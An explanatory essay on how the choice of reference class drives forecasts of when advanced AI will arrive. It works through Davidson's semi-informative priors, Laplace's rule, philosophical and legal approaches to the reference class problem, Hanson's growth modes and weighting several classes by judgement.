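# Partial pooling of reference classes in forecasting advanced AI

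## Why forecasts of advanced AI depend on the comparison chosen

Many forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive start from how often people have managed something comparable and how long it took them. But advanced AI resembles several quite different things, and each comparison gives a different estimate.

Forecasters who agree on every fact about AI could still differ by a factor of two on the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives within fifty years, because they compare it with different things. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Tom Davidson, 2021) defines AGI as software that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. One forecaster might see AGI as an ambitious engineering goal, another as a technology that would transform the economy, and another as an unsolved research problem, something like a mathematical conjecture.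 Davidson put the chance of success in a single year at about 1 in 300 for engineering goals (a cautious estimate), under 1 in 130 for transformative technologies, and about 1 in 170 for conjectures. Over fifty years, a steady annual chance of 1 in 300 gives AGI roughly a 15% chance of arriving, 1 in 170 gives 26%, and 1 in 130 gives 32%.

Partial pooling is a statistical technique for estimating several related quantities at once, so that each estimate uses information from the others. Whether it offers a principled solution to this problem depends on what exactly goes wrong when the comparison changes.

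### The outside view and the inside view

A *reference class* is a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar to the current one and uses to make a starting estimate. The *base rate* is how often the outcome being forecast occurred in that class, such as the share of similar projects that failed.

Daniel Kahneman learned the value of base rates from a textbook project in the 1970s, which he describes in *Beware the 'inside view'*. His team was writing a textbook on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took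 another eight years to finish its book. Fox had already known the other teams' record when he wrote down his own estimate, yet that estimate was in line with everyone else's.

Kahneman and Amos Tversky later called the team's original approach the *inside view*, a forecast from the details of the case itself, such as the plan, the chapters already written and the pace so far. The *outside view* is a forecast from the record of similar cases. It gives a baseline, which the forecaster then adjusts for whatever is special about the case. Fox rated the team slightly below average, so the adjustment would have made the forecast slightly more pessimistic. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes the broader habit behind the mistake, which is decision makers' tendency to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

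In discussions of AI, people now use "outside view" for many other things, including trend extrapolation, deference to experts and even the feeling that a claim is too strange to be true. Kahneman uses the term more narrowly. He regards the accuracy of Fox's figures as a fluke and defends the outside view on general grounds, provided that the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly. That choice was fairly easy for the textbook because other teams had written curricula from scratch, Fox knew quite a few of them, and nobody in the room had a rival class to propose. It is harder for AGI, which has no such obvious set of similar cases.

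### The reference class problem

Philosophers worried about this long before anyone tried to forecast AI. The English logician John Venn pointed out in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) that any person or event has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. In one of Venn's examples, nine in ten Englishmen come to harm by living in Madeira, while nine in ten people with tuberculosis benefit from living there, so the prognosis for an Englishman with tuberculosis depends on which class a doctor uses. Hans Reichenbach, who held that probabilities are frequencies, gave the standard statement of this *reference class problem* in *The Theory of Probability* (1949). To find the probability of a single future event, one must first put the event in a class, but it fits into many classes that yield different probabilities.

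The choice of comparison still has practical consequences in medicine. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, discusses the 87% risk of breast cancer that doctors gave the actor Angelina Jolie. They presumably based the figure on statistics for women with a particular genetic mutation, but other doctors might have put her in a different category. Höltgen thinks every probability depends on how the case is described, even in a casino. A gambler who gives each face of a fair die the same chance considers only the die's symmetry. The chances change with more information, and in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than is possible from the wheel's symmetry alone.

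Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, separated two problems that usually arise together. The metaphysical problem concerns what probabilities are, and whether an event has a single probability if the number changes with the reference class. Hájek argues that probability is fundamentally relative. The basic quantity is a conditional probability, the probability of an event given some description of the case, and several of these can be correct at once. This makes the metaphysical problem much less troubling, but it leaves the epistemic problem of which conditional probability should guide someone who has to form an opinion or make a decision.

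Hájek argues that the reference class problem affects Bayesians, who treat a probability as a degree of belief, as well as people who equate probability with frequency. Bayesians can reply that one should condition on everything one knows and forget about classes. But this requires a probability for the event *given* everything one knows, and something has to fix that number. A very permissive Bayesian asks only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another, which allows almost any forecast and so gives no guidance. A stricter Bayesian also asks that beliefs fit something in the world, such as observed frequencies, and then has to say which frequencies.

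Applied to AGI, the question is which of these to use:

- P(success this year | ambitious engineering goal)
- P(success this year | economy-transforming technology)
- P(success this year | unsolved research problem)

AGI arguably fits all three descriptions, so a forecaster needs the probability given all of them together. The three separate probabilities do not determine it, as Venn's example shows. If Englishmen with tuberculosis make up less than a tenth of Englishmen and less than a tenth of tuberculosis patients, both of the nine-in-ten statistics would hold whether Madeira helped every one of them or harmed every one of them. A doctor could at least count outcomes among Englishmen with tuberculosis, but for AGI there are hardly any past cases to count. Davidson thought that very few past developments, possibly none, had an impact comparable to AGI's, and requiring the other two properties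 as well can only reduce that number.

Checking a forecast against results also requires choosing a comparison. Höltgen argues that probabilities are useful when they are calibrated, meaning that over some set of events the predicted probabilities add up to the number that happen. Doctors can check this over many patients, but a forecaster of AGI has only one event, so someone has to decide which other events are similar enough to include in the check.

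### Milestones and growth rates

How much trouble this causes depends on what someone wants to forecast. Many AI forecasts give a date for a milestone, such as AGI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast another milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. It is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI. They think it will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

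Other forecasts concern a rate of growth. One popular quantity is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, puts its growth for leading language models at fivefold each year since 2020. Another is the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which an AI system has a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, first estimated in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. It has since found faster growth from 2024 on.

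AGI has not been achieved, so every year since 1956, when the field is usually held to have begun, counts as a failure. Dividing successes by attempts would wrongly give a probability of zero, because an unbroken run of failures doesn't make future failure certain. Any usable estimate has to draw on something outside AGI's own record, such as a reference class.

Growth rates are much easier to estimate and check, because each new model or chip adds a data point and a forecaster can compare last year's extrapolation with what happened. New data also change forecasts quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published three months after the project's forecasting model, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. But forecasters still have to choose a comparison. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of AI chips sold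 each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so someone projecting it to 2030 has to decide which of those periods the coming years will resemble.

Forecasting a milestone date from a growth rate also requires a threshold. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define the Automated Coder as an AI so good at programming that the top AI company, if it had to choose, would give up all its human programmers before it gave up coding with AI. They had been using time horizons to forecast this milestone, but listed a huge weakness of the method: nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to the milestone, or whether any finite one does. The date also depends on which trend they extrapolate. In their November update, extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gave late 2027 for the Superhuman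 AI Researcher, while extrapolating how much faster staff report working with AI gave mid-2028.

Still, those two dates are less than a year apart, and both are far earlier than any historical base rate suggests. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is if anything a harder standard than Davidson's AGI. None of the three annual rates at the start of this discussion implies even a 1% chance by then. The gap comes mostly from the evidence each forecast uses. Davidson deliberately set aside how far the field had come, and asked what someone should believe if all they had known since 1956 was how much effort went into AI and that AGI had not yet appeared. The biggest influence on Lifland and colleagues was METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is now making AI progress. Davidson offered the historical figure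 as a starting point to be updated with further evidence, so the two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, though it would take a lot of updating to get from a figure that low to even odds.

### Annual rates, priors and posteriors

An *annual rate* is the probability that a milestone arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. To estimate this rate for mathematical conjectures, we can use Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, which collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, recorded when mathematicians posed and resolved them, and estimated the share still open as the years passed. That share fell roughly exponentially, with a half-life of 117 years. If the annual rate is a constant r, the share still open after 117 years should be (1 − r)^117. Setting this equal to one half gives r ≈ 0.0059, or about 1 in 170.

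Davidson considered these data the best available for any of the classes, but they are still shaky. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone eventually solved it, and a conjecture may be famous because it was hard. The list also stops in 2020. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had made ten mathematical advances, including solutions to three of Paul Erdős's problems. A rate from when people did all the mathematics may be a poor guide to how long conjectures last now, let alone when AGI will arrive.

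A rate like this enters a forecast as part of a *prior*, the probability distribution a forecaster holds before taking some data into account. The distribution afterwards is the *posterior*. Davidson illustrates this update with a traveller who sees no rain in the first ten days in an unfamiliar country. A traveller who began by giving rain a 1 in 2 chance each day should now give it 1 in 12, and one who began at 1 in 50 should now give it 1 in 60. The same data reduce the higher estimate by five-sixths and the lower one by only one-sixth.

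Suppose the traveller thinks that every day has the same chance of rain but doesn't know what that chance is, and represents this uncertainty with the distribution Davidson uses here, a beta distribution with parameters 1 and X − 1. The traveller's estimate of the chance of rain is then 1/X for the first day and 1/(X + n) after n dry days. In the AGI version, as Epoch AI's guide to Davidson's framework explains, calendar years replace days and AGI replaces rain, and each year has the same unknown probability of success. The forecaster's estimate of that probability falls as failures accumulate, even though the probability itself stays constant. This is why the fifty-year figures above, which took each rate as known, are slightly too high for someone who is unsure of the rate.

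When a milestone has never happened, the record contains only periods without it. If the reference class gives a low starting rate, even seventy such periods change the estimate only slightly, so the final forecast stays close to that rate.

### Four ways to respond

Forecasters can try to find the single class that most resembles advanced AI and use only its record. They can also take a number from each of several classes and weigh these by judgement, as Davidson did. In partial pooling, a hierarchical model determines much of the weighting. It treats the rate for each class as a draw from a common distribution and estimates that distribution together with the rates. Forecasters can also work without reference classes and build a causal model of what drives AI progress, including compute and the automation of research.

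## The case for choosing one best reference class

People often forecast better when they use one comparison and ignore everything else they know. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes some of the evidence in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. In one experiment, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they said they usually did. They would have forecast better by asking only when they finished last time.

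A supporter of single-class forecasts wants to do the same for harder questions. The forecaster picks a class by some rule and uses its record as the forecast, without adjusting it. The forecast is only as good as the rule for picking the class, and philosophers, lawyers and economists have proposed quite different rules.

### The narrowest class with adequate statistics

The best-known rule, Reichenbach's, is to find the narrowest class that has suitable statistics and treat the frequency in that class as the probability for the case (Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, 1996, *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*). *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision* (Wallmann, 2017) gives an example. If 27.3% of male Austrians smoke, and all we know about Roland is that he is a male Austrian, the probability that he smokes is 0.273. If we then learn that he is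 32, and that 35.7% of male Austrians aged 32 smoke, the probability becomes 0.357.

Narrower classes are more relevant, but they have fewer members, so their statistics are less precise. A class defined by everything we know about Roland contains only Roland. Reichenbach's rule therefore depends heavily on what counts as "suitable" statistics, which Bacchus and colleagues say is not easy to define. Suppose we know that exactly 27.3% of male Austrians smoke, but only that the figure for 32-year-olds is between 20% and 50%. It is then unclear whether to use the more precise figure or the more relevant one.

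Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng answered this by checking whether the two ranges conflict. If one range lies inside the other, the forecaster uses the tighter one, which gives 27.3% for Roland. If neither lies inside the other, the forecaster uses the narrower class. Wallmann shows that this makes the answer unstable. If the narrow class has a range of 20% to 60% and the broad class has a rate of 20%, the answer is 20%. If the broad rate is 19%, the answer is the range from 20% to 60%. The method also treats every value in a range alike, although values near the middle are usually the most likely when the range comes from a sample.

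Paul Thorn, another philosopher, tried averaging the possible values for the narrow class. In his example, Bill belongs to a military company of 100 people, 25 of whom are non-commissioned officers (NCOs). He is also in its ten-person command unit, where the share of NCOs is either 20% or 30%. Thorn counts how many of the possible ten-person groups from the company have each share. This gives 20% a weight of 0.515 and 30% a weight of 0.485, so Bill has a 24.85% chance of being an NCO.

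That seems less reasonable when the numbers change. Wallmann calculates that Bill's chance is 26.6% if the higher possibility is 40% instead of 30%, 24.6% if it is 50%, and 21.6% if it is 60%. The estimate drops because a random group of ten would rarely contain six NCOs, but a command unit isn't a random group. People sort smokers by age or education because these make a difference to smoking, so the classes people actually use vary much more than random groups do.

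Wallmann's own solution starts with a prior based on how much such subclasses tend to differ from the broader class, then updates it on a sample from the narrow class. If eight out of sixteen 32-year-olds in a sample smoke, the estimate for Roland would normally fall somewhere between 27.3% and 50%, and it would approach the narrow class's own rate as the sample grew. This is the most convincing of the three methods, but both classes contribute to the answer, so it is hardly a single-class forecast. It also requires knowing how much subclasses typically differ, which Wallmann leaves for further research. It would help little with AGI, because the narrow class of technologies comparable to AGI has almost no members. The estimate would stay close to that of the broad class, and the forecaster would still have to choose the broad class.

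### When neither class contains the other

The candidate reference classes for AGI overlap, but none is a subset of another. For example, some engineering goals transform the economy and some don't. Reichenbach thought that in such cases we could only collect more data on the overlap. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, argues that we can often do better.

Suppose Robert lives in a south-facing flat on the third floor. We know that 60% of residents in south-facing flats own a car, as do 40% of residents on the third floor, but we know nothing about people who are in both groups. Thorn imagines all the pairs made up of one resident from each group, and keeps only those in which both people own a car or neither does. Robert paired with himself must be one of these. Of all the original pairs, 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% consist of two owners and 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of two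 non-owners. Half of the pairs that remain are therefore owners, and Robert's probability is 50%. In general, for classes with rates r₁ and r₂:

p = r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂))

Combining rates of 40% and 70% gives 14/23, or about 61%, whereas Kyburg and Teng would say only that the answer lies between 40% and 70%. Combining rates of 60% and 70% gives about 78%, which is higher than either. Thorn defends this result by arguing that two characteristics that each make car ownership likely should make it even more likely together.

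The formula is much less plausible for rare events. Davidson's annual rates of 1 in 300 for engineering goals and 1 in 170 for conjectures would combine to give about 1 in 50,000. This happens because Thorn's formula treats 50% as neutral, so any lower rate counts as evidence against success. Yet a success rate of 1 in 170 a year could be high for a hard problem. A related method from the philosopher John Pollock replaces the 50% with the overall frequency of the outcome. If that frequency is 1 in 200, the two classes combine to give 1 in 255, and if it is 1 in 1,000, they give 1 in 52. So the forecaster needs another reference class to supply the overall frequency, and the answer is very sensitive to it.

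### Choosing the class by statistical model selection

Edward Cheng, a legal scholar, suggested using data to choose the reference class. In *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng, 2009), he imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. She wants the court to compare her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, because their background risk is low. The defendant points out that she smokes, which suggests comparing her with smokers instead. Both classes sound natural, so a jury's intuition is little help in choosing between them.

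Cheng argues that this is the same problem as choosing a statistical model. A very narrow class is like a curve that bends to pass through every point on a graph. It fits random noise as well as the real pattern, and so it predicts new cases badly. A very broad class is like a straight line through data that clearly curve. Statisticians have criteria for balancing the two errors, and Cheng favours the Akaike Information Criterion (AIC) or something similar:

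AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of quantities estimated from the data, and L is the probability the fitted model assigns to the data. A lower AIC is better. A better fit lowers the AIC, and each extra estimated quantity raises it by 2.

Suppose someone wants to forecast whether a software project will overrun, and knows that 12 out of 20 past software projects did, compared with 8 out of 20 building projects. A model with one rate for all 40 projects has an AIC of 57.5, and a model with a separate rate for each type has an AIC of 57.8. The broad class has the slightly lower (better) score, so the forecast is 50%. With ten times as many projects and the same proportions, the scores are 556.5 and 542.4. The narrow class then has the better score, so the forecast is 60%.

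This rule is attractive because nobody has to decide in advance how many cases are enough. But it needs outcomes, and the only outcomes for AGI are about seventy years of failure. A run of failures that long has a 79% chance if the annual rate is 1 in 300 and a 66% chance if it is 1 in 170. That is almost no reason to prefer one rate to the other, and the fit keeps improving as the rate falls to zero. A forecaster could instead run the comparison on past technologies and conjectures, which have plenty of outcomes. This would show whether the two groups have different success rates, but not which group AGI belongs in.

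Cheng's method can pick the better of the two sides' proposed classes, which is all a court needs, though he didn't claim it could identify the best possible class. In a 2010 reply, *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, Franklin accepted Cheng's approach as workable but thought it would often be enough to check which features correlate with the outcome and use the class of cases that share all the relevant ones. In one case, a court had to estimate how much heroin a Nigerian smuggler had carried through JFK airport on earlier trips, and it used other Nigerian smugglers caught there in the same period. That class ignored his day job as a toll collector, which was presumably irrelevant to the amount he carried.

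This also fails when few cases share all the relevant features. Franklin gives the example of a Texan philosopher in a world where 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires. Thorn's formula would give the philosopher a 50% chance of being a millionaire. Franklin regards the problem as unsolved, and thinks any combination of such conflicting figures is unreliable even if correct.

### Hanson's growth modes

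The economist Robin Hanson instead judges a reference class by whether researchers have already found the concepts behind it useful. He applied this test to machine intelligence in 2008, using the history of economic growth.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson divides human history into three eras of fairly steady growth. The number of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years. The farming population doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. After the Industrial Revolution, the world economy came to double about every 15 years, 60 times as fast again. Each transition took less time than the economy had previously needed to double.

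Hanson infers that another transition of this kind would leave the economy doubling every week to every month. (Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months, so his range is faster than these two jumps imply.) He estimates the date by counting doublings. The hunting era had nine and the farming era seven, while the industrial era had already had ten, so a new transition seemed overdue. Animal brains doubled in size sixteen times before humans appeared, and if the industrial era also lasts sixteen doublings, the next transition comes around 2075.

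None of this shows that AI would be the cause, which Hanson argues separately. Most innovations, he says, affect too small a part of the economy. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly make manufacturing capital cheaper, and that was less than 10% of US GDP. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a machine that could replace human labour would affect nearly everything.

Hanson expected people to object that the next transition would be an exception. In *Outside View of Singularity*, he compared this objection to the belief that the old rules no longer applied to dot-com companies, and recommended "a wary open mind". His deeper reason for trusting the growth record is that people can easily invent theories about the distant future but can't test them there. Muehlhauser's *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) quotes Hanson's advice to rely on concepts that have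 worked on familiar problems. When Yudkowsky asked in *Whence Your Abstractions?* where the categories came from, Hanson replied that he relied mostly on the economics of growth, whose concepts thousands of researchers had vetted over decades.

*Vet Abstractions* argues that a forecaster should borrow a comparison that has already proved useful. This is sensible advice, but a long-established research community can still be wrong, and a commenter on Hanson's post gave the example of medicine before the twentieth century. The vetting also covers less of Hanson's forecast than he suggests. Economists have spent decades measuring and explaining growth, but that doesn't test whether the jumps between eras are similar enough to predict the next one. Human history has only two such jumps, and Hanson calls the earlier ones very speculative.

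### Reference class tennis

The first of Yudkowsky's two complaints about forecasts like this is that everybody seems to find a different reference class and get a different answer, which he calls "reference class tennis". In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he contrasts Hanson's growth modes with the class chosen by another blogger, who put the singularity among beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. If Yudkowsky had to choose a class, he would compare self-improving AI to the origin of life and the arrival of human designers, and conclude that anyone who expected things to go on much as before would look far too conservative. Whatever happened, one of the three could say afterwards that it had resembled their class.

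Forecasters have many more classes to choose from. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) lists records of improvement in chess programs, computer chips, scientific output and human evolution, which follow differently shaped curves. He warns against searching such a list for the class that behaves as you already expect AI to behave. He prefers to reason about causes and accept vaguer predictions.

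Yudkowsky also objects that the answers are too precise. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he criticizes a forecast that puts the next era's doubling time between one and twelve months, because he thinks nobody knows enough to be that specific. Even if the next jump came from the same distribution as the last two, its size would have only a one in three chance of falling between theirs, so a range based on two past jumps should be much wider than the gap between them.

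Hanson replied that he had never claimed there was one true analogy. He preferred categories that "a substantial intellectual community working on related problems" had found useful. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, he added that people should compare the reliability, ambiguity and track records of their concepts. This is a fair answer to the more frivolous kind of reference class tennis, because most of the classes someone could invent have no track record. But it doesn't single out one class, because economists study individual technologies as well as growth eras, and their work could just as well support Davidson's class of transformative technologies. The reply also doesn't address excessive precision, though Hanson could do so by keeping his class and giving a wider range.

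### What a forecaster gains from a single class

The main practical advantage of using a single class is that other people can see where the number came from. Davidson's 1 in 170 for conjectures comes from a list that anyone can inspect, and a critic can object to the list or to the comparison with AGI. It is harder to argue with a forecaster who has mixed several classes and adjusted the result by feel.

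Choosing one class also leaves a forecaster less room to adjust the answer. A forecaster who picks one of Davidson's three classes has only three annual rates to choose from, while one who weights all three can get any rate between the lowest and the highest. Choosing among three rates that differ by a factor of two still leaves a lot of freedom. The restriction helps most if the forecaster commits to a class before learning its rate, which the parties to a lawsuit have a strong incentive not to do.

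A fixed rule is also easy to score. A forecaster could apply the rule "use the narrowest class with at least thirty cases" to hundreds of resolved questions and check how accurate the forecasts were. A good score would be a reason to trust the rule on similar questions, such as how long a textbook takes to write. It would be much less reason to trust the rule on AGI, where no sensible class that narrow has thirty cases. Muehlhauser concluded that for difficult questions like this one, forecasters should use several reference classes and weight them by relevance.

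## Weighing several classes by judgement

*Model Combination and Adjustment* compares choosing a restaurant on a first visit to San Francisco to weighting several reference classes by relevance. You can consider online reviews, a friend's opinion and your usual liking for Asian food, and trust each according to how well it tends to predict what you enjoy. But if you have just eaten a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour, that should probably override the reviews.

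Muehlhauser suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", because "the" favors one class and hides the uncertainty about which class to use. The habit is useful, but it doesn't determine how much weight each class should get.

The standard Bayesian way of averaging models doesn't entirely solve this either. In a 2011 paper summarised by a commenter on Muehlhauser's essay, Monteith and colleagues investigated why this method often does worse in tests than cruder ones. The method allows for uncertainty about which model is correct, but assumes that only one is. They got better results by assigning probabilities to combinations of models. Their point applies to reference classes too, since AGI could easily resemble both an engineering goal and a mathematical conjecture to some extent.

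### Relevance and sample size

An example from a forecasting course shows how someone might set the weights. The staff had to estimate the chance that *Will*, an autobiography, would be among Amazon's three best-selling nonfiction books that week. It had been first the week before and seventh the week before that. One of them collected six weeks of rankings and found four possible classes:

- Of 15 books in the top three, 5 were still there a week later.
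- Of 5 books in first place, 1 was in the top three a week later.
- Of 4 books in the top three that had been in the top eight a week earlier, 1 stayed in the top three.
- Of 2 books in first place that had been in the top eight a week earlier, 1 stayed in the top three.

The class most like *Will* had only two members, and the largest class was the least like it. An average weighted by a score out of ten for each class's size and relevance came to about 30%. This seemed too low, because a third of all top-three books kept their place, and a book in first place should have a better chance than most of them.

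The forecaster then treated the rate in each class as a noisy measurement of the chance for *Will*. A class can mislead because its members differ from *Will*, or because the sample is too small to show the class's true rate. If σ is a guess at how far the class's true rate differs from the chance for *Will*, p is the rate in the sample and n is the number of books, the weight is:

weight = 1 / (σ² + p(1 − p)/(n − 1))

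The forecaster guessed that σ was 7 percentage points for the closest class and 10 for the others, and added 10 points to the rate for the top-three class because *Will* had been first. The closest class then got about 5% of the weight and the top-three class about half, which raised the average to 34%. The forecaster then gave less weight to the class of first-place books, because those books were also in the top-three class and so partly repeated the same evidence. This raised the forecast to 36%.

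A colleague did better by noticing that autobiographies often stay in the top three for a while and that *Will* had been particularly well received. The colleague put the chance that it would stay well above 50%, and it did. One book is little evidence about which method is better, but the first forecaster also advised against spending too long on the weights when there might be new information to find.

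The formula still helps because it separates relevance from sample size. More weeks of bestseller rankings would show whether 10 points was a sensible guess for σ, but there is no similar way to check how far AGI's annual rate differs from the rate for conjectures.

### Laplace's rule and its starting point

Davidson's 2021 report applies this approach to AI in much more detail. Some of its forecasts are out of date, but its reference classes and its method for updating on failure are still useful. The report starts with a rule that uses no reference classes.

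The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, according to someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the daily chance was constant but unknown, and that every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start. For AGI, let p be the chance of success in a year. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so after n failures the average value of p is:

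E(p) = ∫p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures since 1956, so the chance of success in the next year was 1 in 66. The estimate falls a little with each further failure, and the chance of getting through the next 16 years without AGI is:

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%

Laplace's rule therefore gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

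Laplace's rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research, when n (the number of failures) was zero, and a 91% chance in the first ten years. People in 1956 knew that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, but the rule doesn't account for this. Davidson argues that because the rule's estimates start far too high, they are still too high after 64 failures.

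The starting point of 1/2 also makes the forecast depend on an arbitrary unit of time. The chance of AGI in the first decade is 83% if each attempt lasts two years instead of one, and 99% if each lasts a month.

### A lower first-trial probability

Davidson's solution is to let the forecaster choose the starting estimate, which he calls the *first-trial probability*. If this is 1/N, the estimate after n failures is 1/(N + n), as it was for the traveller waiting for rain. Multiplying the yearly chances of failure together, as before, gives the chance of success within the next m years:

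m / (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2, which gives a 16/81, or 20%, chance of AGI by 2036. A first-trial probability of 1 in 300 gives 16/379, or 4.2%. Someone who was certain that the annual rate was 1 in 300, and so learned nothing from the failures, would forecast 5.2%. Sixty-four years without AGI therefore lower the forecast by only one percentage point. This is why Davidson doubted the argument that AGI must be far off because people have tried for so long. In his framework, a very low forecast has to come mainly from thinking initially that AGI was extremely hard.

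The formula assumes one *virtual success*. A first-trial probability of 1 in 300 could represent one success in 300 imaginary attempts or ten successes in 3,000. With more imaginary attempts, each new failure changes the estimate less. With v virtual successes, the estimate after n failures is 1/(N + n/v).

Suppose the first-trial probability is 1 in 100 and a century passes without success. The estimate falls to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, 1 in 110 with ten, and 1 in 1,100 with a tenth of one. Davidson thought the second change was unreasonably small and the third unreasonably large, and preferred values between 0.5 and 1 virtual success. Using 0.5 instead of 1 lowers the 4.2% forecast to 3.6%, so this choice matters much less than the first-trial probability.

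The number of virtual successes should depend partly on how much the reference classes disagree, a connection Davidson credits to two of his reviewers, Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. If AGI might belong to several classes with very different rates, a forecaster should be less confident about its rate and use fewer virtual successes. A first-trial probability of 1 in 300 with one virtual success already allows a lot of uncertainty, with a 90% chance that the true annual rate is between about 1 in 5,800 and 1 in 100. Davidson chose this setting mainly by considering which updates seemed reasonable, rather than calculating it from the differences between his classes as a hierarchical model would.

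### Four classes and no formula

Davidson chose the first-trial probability by listing several reference classes, working out what each implied and considering how relevant each was to AGI. He called all the resulting arguments fairly weak.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific or engineering field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most informative |
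| High-impact technology that such a field was trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a more aggressive assumption | Weakly informative |
| Technological development that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjecture | About 1/170 | Least informative |

For ambitious technologies, Davidson listed 11 major achievements, which took a median of 75 years. With one virtual success, that median alone would suggest a first-trial probability of 1 in 76. But the list contains only successes, and AGI may be harder than most of them, so he chose a cautious estimate of 1 in 300, which gives AGI a 25% chance in its first century. The reduction from 1 in 76 to 1 in 300 rests on his judgement and is larger than the difference between 1 in 300 and the rate for conjectures.

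Davidson used the technologies under development in 2020 to check whether the method predicts too many breakthroughs. He supposed that researchers were trying to build ten transformative technologies and that fewer than 0.5 of them, on average, would arrive in ten years. Each must then have an annual chance below 1 in 200. A first-trial probability of 1 in 100 falls to that level after a century of failure, so the first-trial probability must be below 1 in 100. If fewer than 0.25 arrivals are expected, that limit drops to 1 in 300. He put little trust in these exact numbers, but he thought a method that made absurd predictions about other technologies shouldn't be trusted on AGI.

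The limit for transformative developments assumes that history contains two of them and that the chance of one occurring in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. AGI is only one of the developments that could transform society, so its chance should be lower. Solving a conjecture is probably not much like building AGI.

Davidson found no precise formula useful for combining these figures. He favoured a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, preferably towards the higher end, and if forced to give one number would choose about 1 in 300, "perhaps higher". A formula is difficult to apply partly because two of the four classes supply only upper limits. Averaging an upper limit with an estimate makes little sense, and the limits also complicate statistical pooling.

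His final figure matches the cautious estimate from the class he considered most informative. The other classes mainly provide reasons to reject the optimistic estimate of 1 in 50, so the result is close to a single-class forecast with some checks. The checks are valuable, but someone who thinks conjectures deserve more weight can't calculate how much the forecast should change, because nobody knows how much weight conjectures had.

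The choice makes a large difference. A first-trial probability of 1 in 1,000 gives a 1.5% chance of AGI by 2036, and 1 in 100 gives 8.9%. Davidson thought people could reasonably differ from his figures for each class by a factor of three or more. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) likewise identifies the choice of reference classes as one of the two most important parts of the framework, along with the increase in the forecast that comes from counting something other than years.

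### Counting research effort instead of years

If AGI depends on how much work people do, a fast-growing field should reach its goal sooner than a slow-growing one. Davidson therefore tried treating each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI as one attempt at AGI. He assumed this total grows by 4.3% a year in a typical field and by about 11% in AI, based on growth in the number of published papers.

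At these rates, AI makes about 2.5 times as many attempts a year as a typical field. The 64 years up to 2020 therefore count as about 160 ordinary years, and the next 16 as about 40. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 for an ordinary year, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(300 + 160 + 40 − 1), or 8%. Faster growth implies more past failures, which lower the estimate, but the additional future attempts raise it by more.

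Counting 1% increases in the largest amount of compute used to develop an AI system gives a central estimate of 15%. Compute was growing even faster than research effort, and Davidson also put half the weight on a much later starting date. On that view, success only became possible once developers could use about as much compute as it would take to run a human brain for two weeks, so most of the earlier failures provide no evidence.

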